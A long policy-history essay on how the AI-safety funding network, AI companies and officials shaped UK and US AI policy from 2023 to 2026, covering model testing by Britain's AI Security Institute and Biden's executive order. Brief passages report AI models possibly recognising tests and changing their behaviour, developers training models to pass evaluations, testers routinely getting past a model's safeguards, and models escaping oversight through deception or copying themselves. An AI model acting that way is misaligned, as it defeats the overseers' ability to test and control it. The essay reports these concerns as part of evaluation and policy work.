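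| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Demand | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None |
| Early signatures | More than 1,000 | More than 350 |
| Famous names | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Bengio | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis |
| Leading AI companies | Few employees and none of the three heads | All three heads and many senior staff |

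Altman thought the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Others said it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from propaganda and bias. The May statement faced the second criticism again but avoided the first, because it dropped the pause and made no proposal that anyone could call impractical. Meyer pointed out that the statement, a single 22-word sentence, was hardly more nuanced than the letter.

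This brought in the company heads, who attracted much of the publicity, but it also obscured what the signatories believed. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed and then wrote within two days, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), that he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He had read the sentence mainly as a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and he concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. If a careful reader could miss the word "extinction", some of the other 350 signatories probably understood the statement differently too.

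Leaving out remedies had another drawback. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the full statement, which contains nothing about how AI might cause extinction, who was responsible or what anybody should do. A politician could agree with all of it without changing anything. Hendrycks hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policy, but people who already had proposals could use the attention first. The week before, Altman and two colleagues had suggested an international agency for AI, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, and Altman also favoured government licences. About a week after the launch, the Center endorsed some measures, including legal liability for AI developers, an idea it took from critics of present harms, but Hinton, Bengio and the company heads had not put their names to those measures.

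The organisers left demands out of the statement so that more people would sign it, but the network may not have had a demand ready. In the same LessWrong discussion, a safety researcher at an AI company admitted being surprised by how suddenly attention arrived, and said that with more warning they would have wanted the network to have more "huge asks" prepared. Even in 2023 there was no programme of regulation that most of the network would have signed. Part of the network did make a large demand in the March letter, which won publicity and plenty of signatures, but the companies did not pause.

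### How officials responded

Sunak had discussed existential threats with the three company heads the week before. He shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that "the government is looking very carefully at this". Jean-Pierre had laughed at the question that spring, but when a reporter asked her about the statement, she answered seriously that the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities.

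The Center's newsletter also presented the Biden administration's plan for AI research as a sign of the White House's new attitude. The plan called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", but the administration had released it on 23 May, a week before the statement. Some American officials were therefore already taking the subject seriously, and Jean-Pierre's laughter may not have reflected what the rest of the government thought.

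In Britain the list of signatories had a more personal connection to government. By 31 May it included Hogarth, whom ministers appointed to chair the Taskforce the next month, and James Phillips, a former science adviser to the prime minister. Hogarth had already published similar views in April, but anyone choosing a chair could now see from the statement that those views were no longer eccentric.

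After its release, the statement was most useful as something to quote. Max Tegmark, who had helped lead the campaign for a pause, cited it to American senators in his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, treating the company heads' signatures as an admission that their own products could be catastrophic. Ursula von der Leyen repeated the sentence in September. At a Senate hearing in July, the opening speaker mentioned dangers that were "not just extinction" and went on to others without defending the word, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*. By then senators had also heard Altman testify and could have seen Hinton's interviews, so the statement was only part of the reason the word had become acceptable.

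### The charge of marketing

Some critics thought the statement served the companies. Meyer argued that its lack of detail must have appealed to people like Altman, because the sentence exaggerated the power of their technology without limiting what they could do. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harm corporations were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

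The signatures do not fit a company campaign very well. Of the first 50 signatories on the 31 May list, 28 were at universities or research institutes, 19 were at technology companies, and three had worked in government or diplomacy. The organisers put famous names first, so people from companies probably made up a smaller share of the full list. Most of the academics had nothing to sell, though professors can have consulting contracts, shares and grants. Hinton had just given up a job at Google. A university researcher had also started the project, and the companies saw the text only after outside experts had.

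Meta's absence is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that talk of extinction was good advertising. If it was, Meta's leaders should have wanted to join in, but they could also have had a commercial reason to stay out. Meta gave some of its models away to researchers, and stricter rules might have hurt it more than its rivals.

The charge is more convincing against the company heads than against the statement. All three signed the May statement, which required no sacrifice from them, but none had signed the earlier letter calling for a pause, which would have interrupted their work. Altman may have sincerely thought a pause unworkable, as he said, but he could sign the statement without proposing anything better. Their signatures are therefore good evidence that they were willing to be associated with the warning, but not of what they would give up because of it.

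In July 2023 Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI, Musk's new AI developer, although his newsletter had warned that such a company would increase competition and leave less time for safety. He took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, according to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*. He told the magazine that he stood by the warning, but that he expected xAI to be among the leading developers and would rather be advising it.

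## What ties to AI company leaders gained and cost

Some people in the network had money, posts or relatives at the leading AI companies, though Dan Hendrycks took no shares when he became xAI's safety adviser. They hoped these ties would make the companies more careful. Critics suspected that the ties made the network, and the governments it advised, go easier on the companies.

### Money, posts and households

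The oldest large tie was between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, which was still a non-profit when it asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the grant's benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI rather than from what the money paid for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and for work on future policy problems. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing the risks.

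Karnofsky shared a house with Christiano and another OpenAI researcher, Dario Amodei, who also advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this with the grant, but from August 2017 it generally stopped publishing such disclosures. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. In October 2023 Politico described the resulting connections in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

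| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016 | Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment round in 2021 |
| Posts | Karnofsky was a director from 2017 to 2021. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was one of four directors. Jason Matheny of RAND was one of five members of the trust that helps choose directors |
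| Family and households | Karnofsky had lived with two of its researchers | Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and had lived with its chief executive |

By 2023 the OpenAI grant gave Open Philanthropy little leverage. It had run out about three years earlier and had never included shares, and Microsoft had since invested more than 400 times as much. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic mattered more because he still had it. He told Politico that he would put any returns back into philanthropy. He would then not get richer himself, but his philanthropy would have more to spend if Anthropic did well, which gives its staff a reason to treat the company leniently.

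A director can see confidential plans and vote to dismiss a chief executive. Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. But he owed duties to the company while choosing which AI policy researchers to fund, and some of those researchers advised governments on how to regulate it. Matheny joined Anthropic's trust in September 2023, the same month the Taskforce named RAND as a partner. RAND said it had checked for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial stake.

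Friendship and marriage can affect whom people call for advice, what they hear early and whom they are willing to criticise in public, even though they give no one a vote. These effects are also the hardest to trace.

None of these ties included anyone making AI policy in Downing Street. Sunak's advisers had their own contacts with the company chiefs through government and venture capital, so they probably did not need the network to make introductions.

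The grant may have mattered more for its effect on OpenAI. If it helped the company survive, the network helped produce ChatGPT and the public alarm it caused in 2023. In a forum debate, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". This person thought OpenAI would more likely have sought investors and created its for-profit arm sooner. Another participant asked whether OpenAI would have impressed Microsoft before its money ran out. Nobody can settle this, but the grant probably affected when OpenAI became commercial more than whether it existed.

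### The OpenAI board crisis

Two of OpenAI's six directors in November 2023 had links to effective altruism: Helen Toner, who worked at CSET and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, they and two other directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, while Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, stayed.

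The directors had not accused Altman of ignoring a particular danger, but many people in the industry blamed effective altruism for his firing. The network lost its voice on the board of the best-known AI company, which was the main thing Open Philanthropy had wanted from its grant. It also learned that a board's legal authority gave it little power when staff and investors opposed its decision. The network's closest remaining ties were with Anthropic, so it depended more on that company's goodwill.

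The crisis came too late to affect the creation of the Taskforce or AISI, but most of the companies had not yet given Britain what they had promised.

### "Early or priority access"

Sunak said in *PM London Tech Week speech* (12 June 2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Under this wording, a company could have given "priority" access after releasing a model. According to TIME, the government and the companies had negotiated the wording but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the wording meant.

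The team most wanted to know whether Britain would get the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. With the weights, officials could run a model on secure government computers, ask it about classified subjects and examine its internal workings. Otherwise, testers would have to connect to the model on the company's computers, where employees might be able to watch.

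Officials asked for the model weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. The companies also feared that other governments, including undemocratic ones, would ask for the same. Officials soon realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They preferred to keep the companies friendly rather than risk losing access altogether.

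AISI's testers still worried that a company that saw their questions could train its model to pass the tests without making it any safer. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that could design advanced experiments with one could do so with the other. AISI had to trust the companies, since it had no obvious way to check what they recorded on their own servers.

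### What the testers could learn

Under these terms, AISI could show that a model was dangerous but not that it was safe. If a model writes a working cyberattack, the testers know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or its safeguards may have hidden what it can do.

Testers can reduce this uncertainty by rewording their questions, giving the model extra software, breaking through its safeguards or training it further. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, to do this well they need companies to provide a version of the model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests, a way to train it further, the company's own test results, and regular conversations with its engineers. They also need time, but a company may be about to release the model. A quick round of automated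 tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report, and deeper tests with outside experts can take several weeks.

Irving said that some experiments were possible only inside the companies, at least with the access AISI had in January 2025, and that AISI would ask for weights again if it needed them. In 2026 The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers were still not told how companies trained their leading models. By then the researchers were studying whether models could recognise a test and change their behaviour, which is harder to rule out without knowing the data they were trained on.

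### Sixteen models and then Mythos

Companies and governments discussed testing again at Bletchley. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), gave governments a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI and Anthropic meant the United States. The statement also recognised that governments had to protect their own citizens from models developed elsewhere, but it did not require any company to give AISI a model. Ministers described the outcome more confidently in a statement on the UK Parliament website, welcoming companies' commitments to work with AISI and allow testing before release.

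By spring 2024 the promise of pre-release testing seemed to be failing. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter repeated a Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given AISI a model before release. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving AISI time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister then at Meta, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Some people privately disputed the report, saying that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models.

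If the report was right, the network's money and friendships did not speed up access. Anthropic had the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, and OpenAI had received $30 million from it, but DeepMind gave access first without a comparable financial tie. DeepMind's London headquarters are a simpler explanation for why it was first.

Access then improved. Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. According to TIME, AISI had tested at least three frontier models before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It also regularly tested models that were already public, so it might have tested many of the other 13 without any promise from the companies.

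The Gemini Ultra test found no significant new risks, according to two people who knew about it. British and American testers jointly found that a version of Claude was better than any other model they had tested at software tasks that could speed up AI research, and that they could routinely get past its safeguards.

AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to its director's *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). In exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic, its staff had found dozens of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

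That was a real gain for a country that controlled neither company. It is less clear how much the tests changed what the companies did. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's simulated attacks on models, said companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. But AISI often doesn't publish its results or reveal whether a company acted on them. Ilott and Leung explained that the results often contained sensitive material and that AISI never certified a model as safe. AISI has good reasons not to publish a method for getting anthrax instructions out of a chatbot. But although outsiders can count the weaknesses it has found, they usually can't tell whether a company delayed or changed a release because of them.

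### Seventeen days in 2026

In September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the White House had reversed its position. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) said the interruption had lasted 17 days. It argued that AISI could no longer take its privileged access for granted, and should also help develop a British industry of private testing firms.

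Britain had spent three years building relationships with the companies, but their goodwill could not protect Britain's access from interference by their own government. An early sign of this problem was the Bletchley statement, which gave the main role in external testing to the country where a model was developed.

### Did the companies get what they wanted?

If the companies captured British policy, they should have got the rules they wanted, and officials should have softened their demands.

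The companies did avoid binding rules in Britain. Labour promised such rules before the 2024 election, and that November Ilott and Leung expected a law to give AISI a statutory basis. But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reported that Britain still had no legal framework for the safety of frontier AI. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to obtain a model or stop its release.

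The March 2023 white paper, published before the three company chiefs visited Downing Street, proposed no new AI law. Their visit therefore could not have caused that decision, though it may have made a law less likely later. Company leaders also disagreed with each other, as Altman called for government licences in America while Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

There is better evidence that officials softened their demands. They gave up on the weights partly to keep the companies friendly, and Irving told TIME that such a relationship was hard to avoid when companies took part voluntarily. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that Britain might lose access to overseas technology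 if it acted alone.

However, AISI has publicly reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which a tester that mainly wanted to please the companies would not have done. Giving up on obtaining the model weights may also have been sensible, since officials could run their planned tests without them.

Britain's position was weak mostly because it had no law on access and little authority over American companies. Its position would have been much the same without Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI or Karnofsky's marriage. The evidence therefore gives some support to Kayser-Bril's version of the capture account, in which companies influenced governments directly, but very little to the version in which donors steered policy.

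### Sunak and Clifford at Anthropic

Two of the people most responsible for Britain's policy in 2023 later went to work for Anthropic. Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser in 2025, after the company approached him. He first had to seek advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which reviewed jobs that former ministers wanted to take. He told the committee that he would advise on economic and geopolitical trends, stay out of British policy and give his fee to a charity he and his wife had founded.

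ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) accepted that Sunak's job with Anthropic was not a reward. He had met the company only as part of a group, on 24 May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to it. But the committee noted that some of his policies could have benefited Anthropic, and that people could reasonably worry about a former prime minister giving it unfair access. It therefore barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic, contacting the government on the company's behalf or advising on its public contracts. These restrictions ran for two years from the day he left office, until July 2026, while the ban on using confidential information had no end date.

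Sunak was still defending public testing in 2026, when he told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

Clifford's move caused more trouble because he still held a public job. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, handling its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, which bought AI services from Anthropic. He said he was joining because decisions about AI should not belong to "any one actor" and because Anthropic took that seriously, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*.

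Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, reported Anthropic's defence that Clifford would withdraw from any matter involving the company and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided what to buy. ARIA and the business department had agreed to these terms. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister and asked how the government had assessed it (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford announced his resignation three days later, on 7 September, but agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. The Next Web cites a report that MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said leaving was his own decision.

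After Matt Clifford resigned, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked when Clifford had told ministers about his job at Anthropic and whether they would publish their assessment (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling called for a legally required waiting period before policymakers could join companies they had been meant to regulate.

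Sunak's and Clifford's jobs at Anthropic are poor evidence that the company used the prospect of jobs to influence government decisions in 2023. Anthropic was much smaller then, there is no sign that either man expected to work there, and people have also moved from AI companies into government, as Irving and Leung did when they joined AISI. Neither Sunak nor Clifford had belonged to the network, so their moves are also little evidence of its influence. The jobs are more concerning for their effect on officials who deal with Anthropic now. These officials know that it has hired people who used to represent the government, and they may be less willing to press a possible future employer.

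## Funded fellows and think tanks in Washington

In Britain, most of the network's researchers joined the government after ministers had decided to act. In Washington, some had worked in the White House since 2021, and by 2023 the network's largest funder was paying for staff in Senate offices. Congress never passed the licensing law that several of these people wanted, but President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included some of their ideas.

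### Think tanks and the White House

Congress and federal agencies get much of their technical advice from think tanks, whose researchers testify at hearings, draft proposals and often move into government jobs. Open Philanthropy funded several. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Open Philanthropy gave CSET, at Georgetown University, $55 million ahead of the center's launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. In spring 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, and let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend both grants. It also gave the Center for a New American Security several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later called for licences for advanced AI. CSET and RAND said donors had no control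 over their conclusions.

People also moved between these institutions and the White House. Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior technology posts there between March 2021 and June 2022. While there, he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Jeff Alstott worked for the White House science office and the National Security Council before joining RAND.

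Buchanan was one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which the administration announced in October 2022, nearly two months before ChatGPT came out. Many effective altruists supported the limits, but so did national security officials who had never worried about an AI catastrophe, and those officials could well have imposed them without CSET's help. Still, the policy shows that the network's people could take part in a major decision before the public was paying attention, provided they were helping officials do something the officials already wanted.

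### How a nonprofit can pay a public servant

Buchanan entered government through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies temporarily borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. The home institution usually keeps paying the person, and the agency may reimburse it. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government repaid it at the end of each month. So although CSET depended on Open Philanthropy for funding, taxpayers covered his work in the White House.

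The Horizon Institute for Public Service uses a different arrangement, in which the nonprofit pays. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had recruited staff for CSET and found it risky to hire technical people with no policy experience. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that there were few programmes he could send them to (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). Open Philanthropy incubated a fellowship to fill the gap and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022.

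Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training in policymaking. Fellows and offices then interview each other, and if both agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work in that office for one or two years. Most earn $105,000 a year, while recent graduates earn $70,000. Press reports cite the 1970 act as the legal basis for fellows in Congress as well as agencies, although the House and Senate also have their own ethics rules about staff paid by outsiders.

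By October 2023 there were more than a dozen of these fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's three main partners on AI legislation, each had one. Others worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, two congressional committees, think tanks and the departments of defence, homeland security and state. Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

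The fellows' influence is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy expected them to help draft legislation, and photographs show two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. But Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Another Horizon fellow helped run the health department's free Covid test and mask programme. Nobody has published evidence that a Horizon fellow wrote a particular provision on catastrophic AI risk.

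### A licence for advanced AI

On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar had set up. The aim was to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems by requiring developers to obtain a licence. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND later confirmed the email and said that Alstott had wanted secrecy because the document was unfinished.

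Five months after ChatGPT's release, part of the network was still following the quiet elite strategy, even for a proposal that only Congress could enact. Matheny was more open about the danger. That month he told senators that people could use large models to develop cyberweapons and biological weapons, which posed "grave risks", according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023).

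Altman soon endorsed licensing, Matheny recommended it to a House committee and in the Washington Post, and Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley included it in a plan for AI legislation. Blumenthal's Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The senator's spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the fellow was working on licensing, but said that Blumenthal made his own decisions. Alstott's paper may have influenced the plan, but Altman's public support is at least as likely to have done so, and the two senators may have included licensing without either.

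Alstott described a similar system to a Senate subcommittee in September. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he proposed independent safety assessments before, during and after the training of the most powerful models, and compared them to the government's reviews of rocket launches. Under his proposal, developers might have to hold back an unsafe model until they had fixed it. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

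Romney's fright did not lead to a law, partly because people who wanted AI regulation disagreed about licences. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that such rules would burden those companies and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Levine was probably right about small firms that never train a model large enough to need a licence. Raji's point applies better to a firm trying to catch up with OpenAI, because the firm would face a new obstacle just as it became a serious competitor. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing, so the network could not rely on support even from the company closest to it.

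Congress was also slow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and another critic of the network, said that many people expected legislators to make one attempt at AI and then lose interest. Biden could not fill the gap alone, because a president can only order agencies to use powers they already have. Even the reporting duty he imposed under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, met legal objections. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that Congress had meant the act for producing and stockpiling goods, not for making companies disclose information.

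The idea of licensing returned briefly in 2026, when the Trump administration considered it for the most powerful models before choosing a lighter approach, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Trump's order of 2 June encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* quotes Representative Lori Trahan as saying around that time that no federal law governed how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems.

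### What RAND contributed to the executive order

RAND worked on Biden's order. In October 2023, about a week before its release, Matheny told colleagues to expect a major executive action from the White House that RAND's analyses had "informed". In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for section 4, which covers safety and security. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, saying it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

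Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited both accounts in a hostile letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also wrote that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's September testimony. The official text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), supports only part of that claim.

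| Alstott's recommendation, September 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters must report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations. | Owners must report them. The Commerce Department must propose rules that make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. |
| Developers must protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft. | Developers above the same threshold must tell the government how they protect their models. |
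| Independent assessors examine these models, and developers could have to hold back unsafe ones. | Developers must report the results of their own safety tests. The government gets no power to stop a release. |
| Companies and agencies get a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems. | The Department of Homeland Security sets up an advisory board on AI security. There is no general safe harbour. |
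| Companies that make DNA to order, or sell machines for making it, must check their customers. | The White House science office writes a screening framework, which includes customer checks, and encourages DNA suppliers to follow it. |
| Somebody must screen any synthetic DNA above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for signs of a pathogen. | The framework covers dangerous sequences. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from suppliers that follow it. |

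The order therefore covered most of the same subjects but turned many of Alstott's requirements into reporting or encouragement. It left out the part of his plan that most resembled a licence. Cruz's claim is true only if addressing a subject in any form counts as adopting the recommendation.

The number 10²⁶ is the best textual evidence of a connection. It counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough guide to the model's capability. Alstott told senators that it was several times more than anyone had yet used, and six weeks later the order set the same threshold. RAND was sending the White House drafts, so the number may have come from RAND. But Alstott had recently worked in the White House and may have been endorsing a figure that officials had already chosen. The thresholds for computing clusters do not match. Alstott suggested 10,000 advanced chips, whereas the order's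 threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would have required tens of thousands of the best chips then on sale.

Two other details reflect the network's concern about loss of control. The order defined dangerous models to include those that could escape human oversight through deception, and it required developers to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself. ARC Evals had run that kind of test on GPT-4 before its release. Neither detail is among Alstott's six recommendations. They could have come from RAND's unpublished drafts or from Buchanan, who was by then the White House adviser on AI. They could also have come from the companies, since the order built on voluntary safety commitments they had made earlier in the year.

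### What came from civil rights groups and unions

Most of the order had nothing to do with RAND's proposals. Section 6 required the Labor Department to consult unions and write guidance for employers on job losses, working conditions and staff monitoring. Section 7 covered discrimination, including the use of AI in criminal sentencing, policing, public benefits, hiring and housing. One of the foundations the order cited was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Venkatasubramanian had helped write for the White House in 2022.

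The Associated Press reported significant pressure from labour and civil rights groups, important allies of Biden's party (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). The American Civil Liberties Union met White House officials, and Biden heard from other advocates at a San Francisco hotel in June. Advocates of both kinds also had access to Congress. The witness list for a Senate hearing on 8 March lists Matheny and Venkatasubramanian on the same panel (U.S. Senate, 2023).

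This complicates the preparation account, because the network was not the only group with a proposal ready when ChatGPT opened a policy window, and its rivals had stronger allies in the governing party. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), said the order's 111 pages suggested an attempt to "paper over" the tension between the network and its rivals. Buchanan gave reporters a kinder explanation, comparing AI policy to a decathlon in which the government could not choose its events, according to Popular Science's *Here’s what to know about President Biden’s sweeping AI executive order*.

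The order's measures on the most powerful models were stronger than those on present harms. The Commerce Department had 90 days to require developers to report on such models. Sections 6 and 7 mostly called for agency reports and guidance, usually within 180 or 365 days. Part of the difference is legal. Civil rights law already covered employers and landlords, so guidance could explain how it applied to AI, while no law dealt specifically with the largest models. Still, the order is poor evidence for the claim that talk of catastrophe crowded out present harms. Raji and Venkatasubramanian were more worried about Congress, which had less time for the subject.

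Section 4, too, was only partly the network's work. It included plans for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, which Biden made a priority after seeing fake images of himself and learning that software could clone a voice from three seconds of audio.

### Why Biden wanted an order

In March 2023 Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show him what AI could do. Levy (2024) wrote in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* that Biden's executive order on AI came about because ChatGPT had "stunned the world". Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled the president saying that the government had to move faster than its normal pace. Biden also thought the government had acted too late on social media.

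Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of AI strategy, had advisers from outside the network. That spring he hosted Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two of Harris's colleagues, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*. Barack Obama had discussed AI with Biden in 2022 and helped shape the policy for months, both men's offices confirmed to the Washington Examiner (*Barack Obama has been working for months*, 2023). Reed also gave some credit to a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which he and Biden watched at Camp David.

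The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had visited in May, and officials could build on the companies' later commitments. Aides who talk to reporters around a signing tend to portray the president as curious and decisive, so their accounts probably leave out some of the people who influenced him. But several of these accounts explain Biden's interest without RAND, and Prabhakar's demonstration came before Alstott's email. The network probably had little influence on Biden's decision to issue an order, but a good deal on what section 4 required.

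In Britain, too, Sunak's interest came largely from company chiefs and his own advisers, and people from the network then designed many of the tests. But Sunak could give £100 million to a new unit without passing a law. In the United States, the network had far more money and people, including fellows in both parties' offices, but it could not get licensing through Congress. It did best where a few officials could decide, but their decisions were easy to undo, as President Trump showed when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

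### The dispute over outside salaries

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on subjects their funders had an interest in. He described Horizon as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their connection with Open Philanthropy, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby group using a seemingly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy staff.

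Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had no policy goals, did not choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk and did not direct them to particular offices. He also said Horizon refused money from donors who wanted specific policies. Levine denied that Open Philanthropy or its grantees were acting for financial gain, and said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows.

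Stretton's description is too simple, because Open Philanthropy was not an AI company and Moskovitz had promised to give away any profit from Anthropic. Horizon's claim of independence also has weaknesses. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy was still inviting applications from people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks", although it welcomed other views. Zwetsloot would not say how much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation. The full disclosure Skaggs demanded would have done Horizon little harm and answered much of the suspicion.

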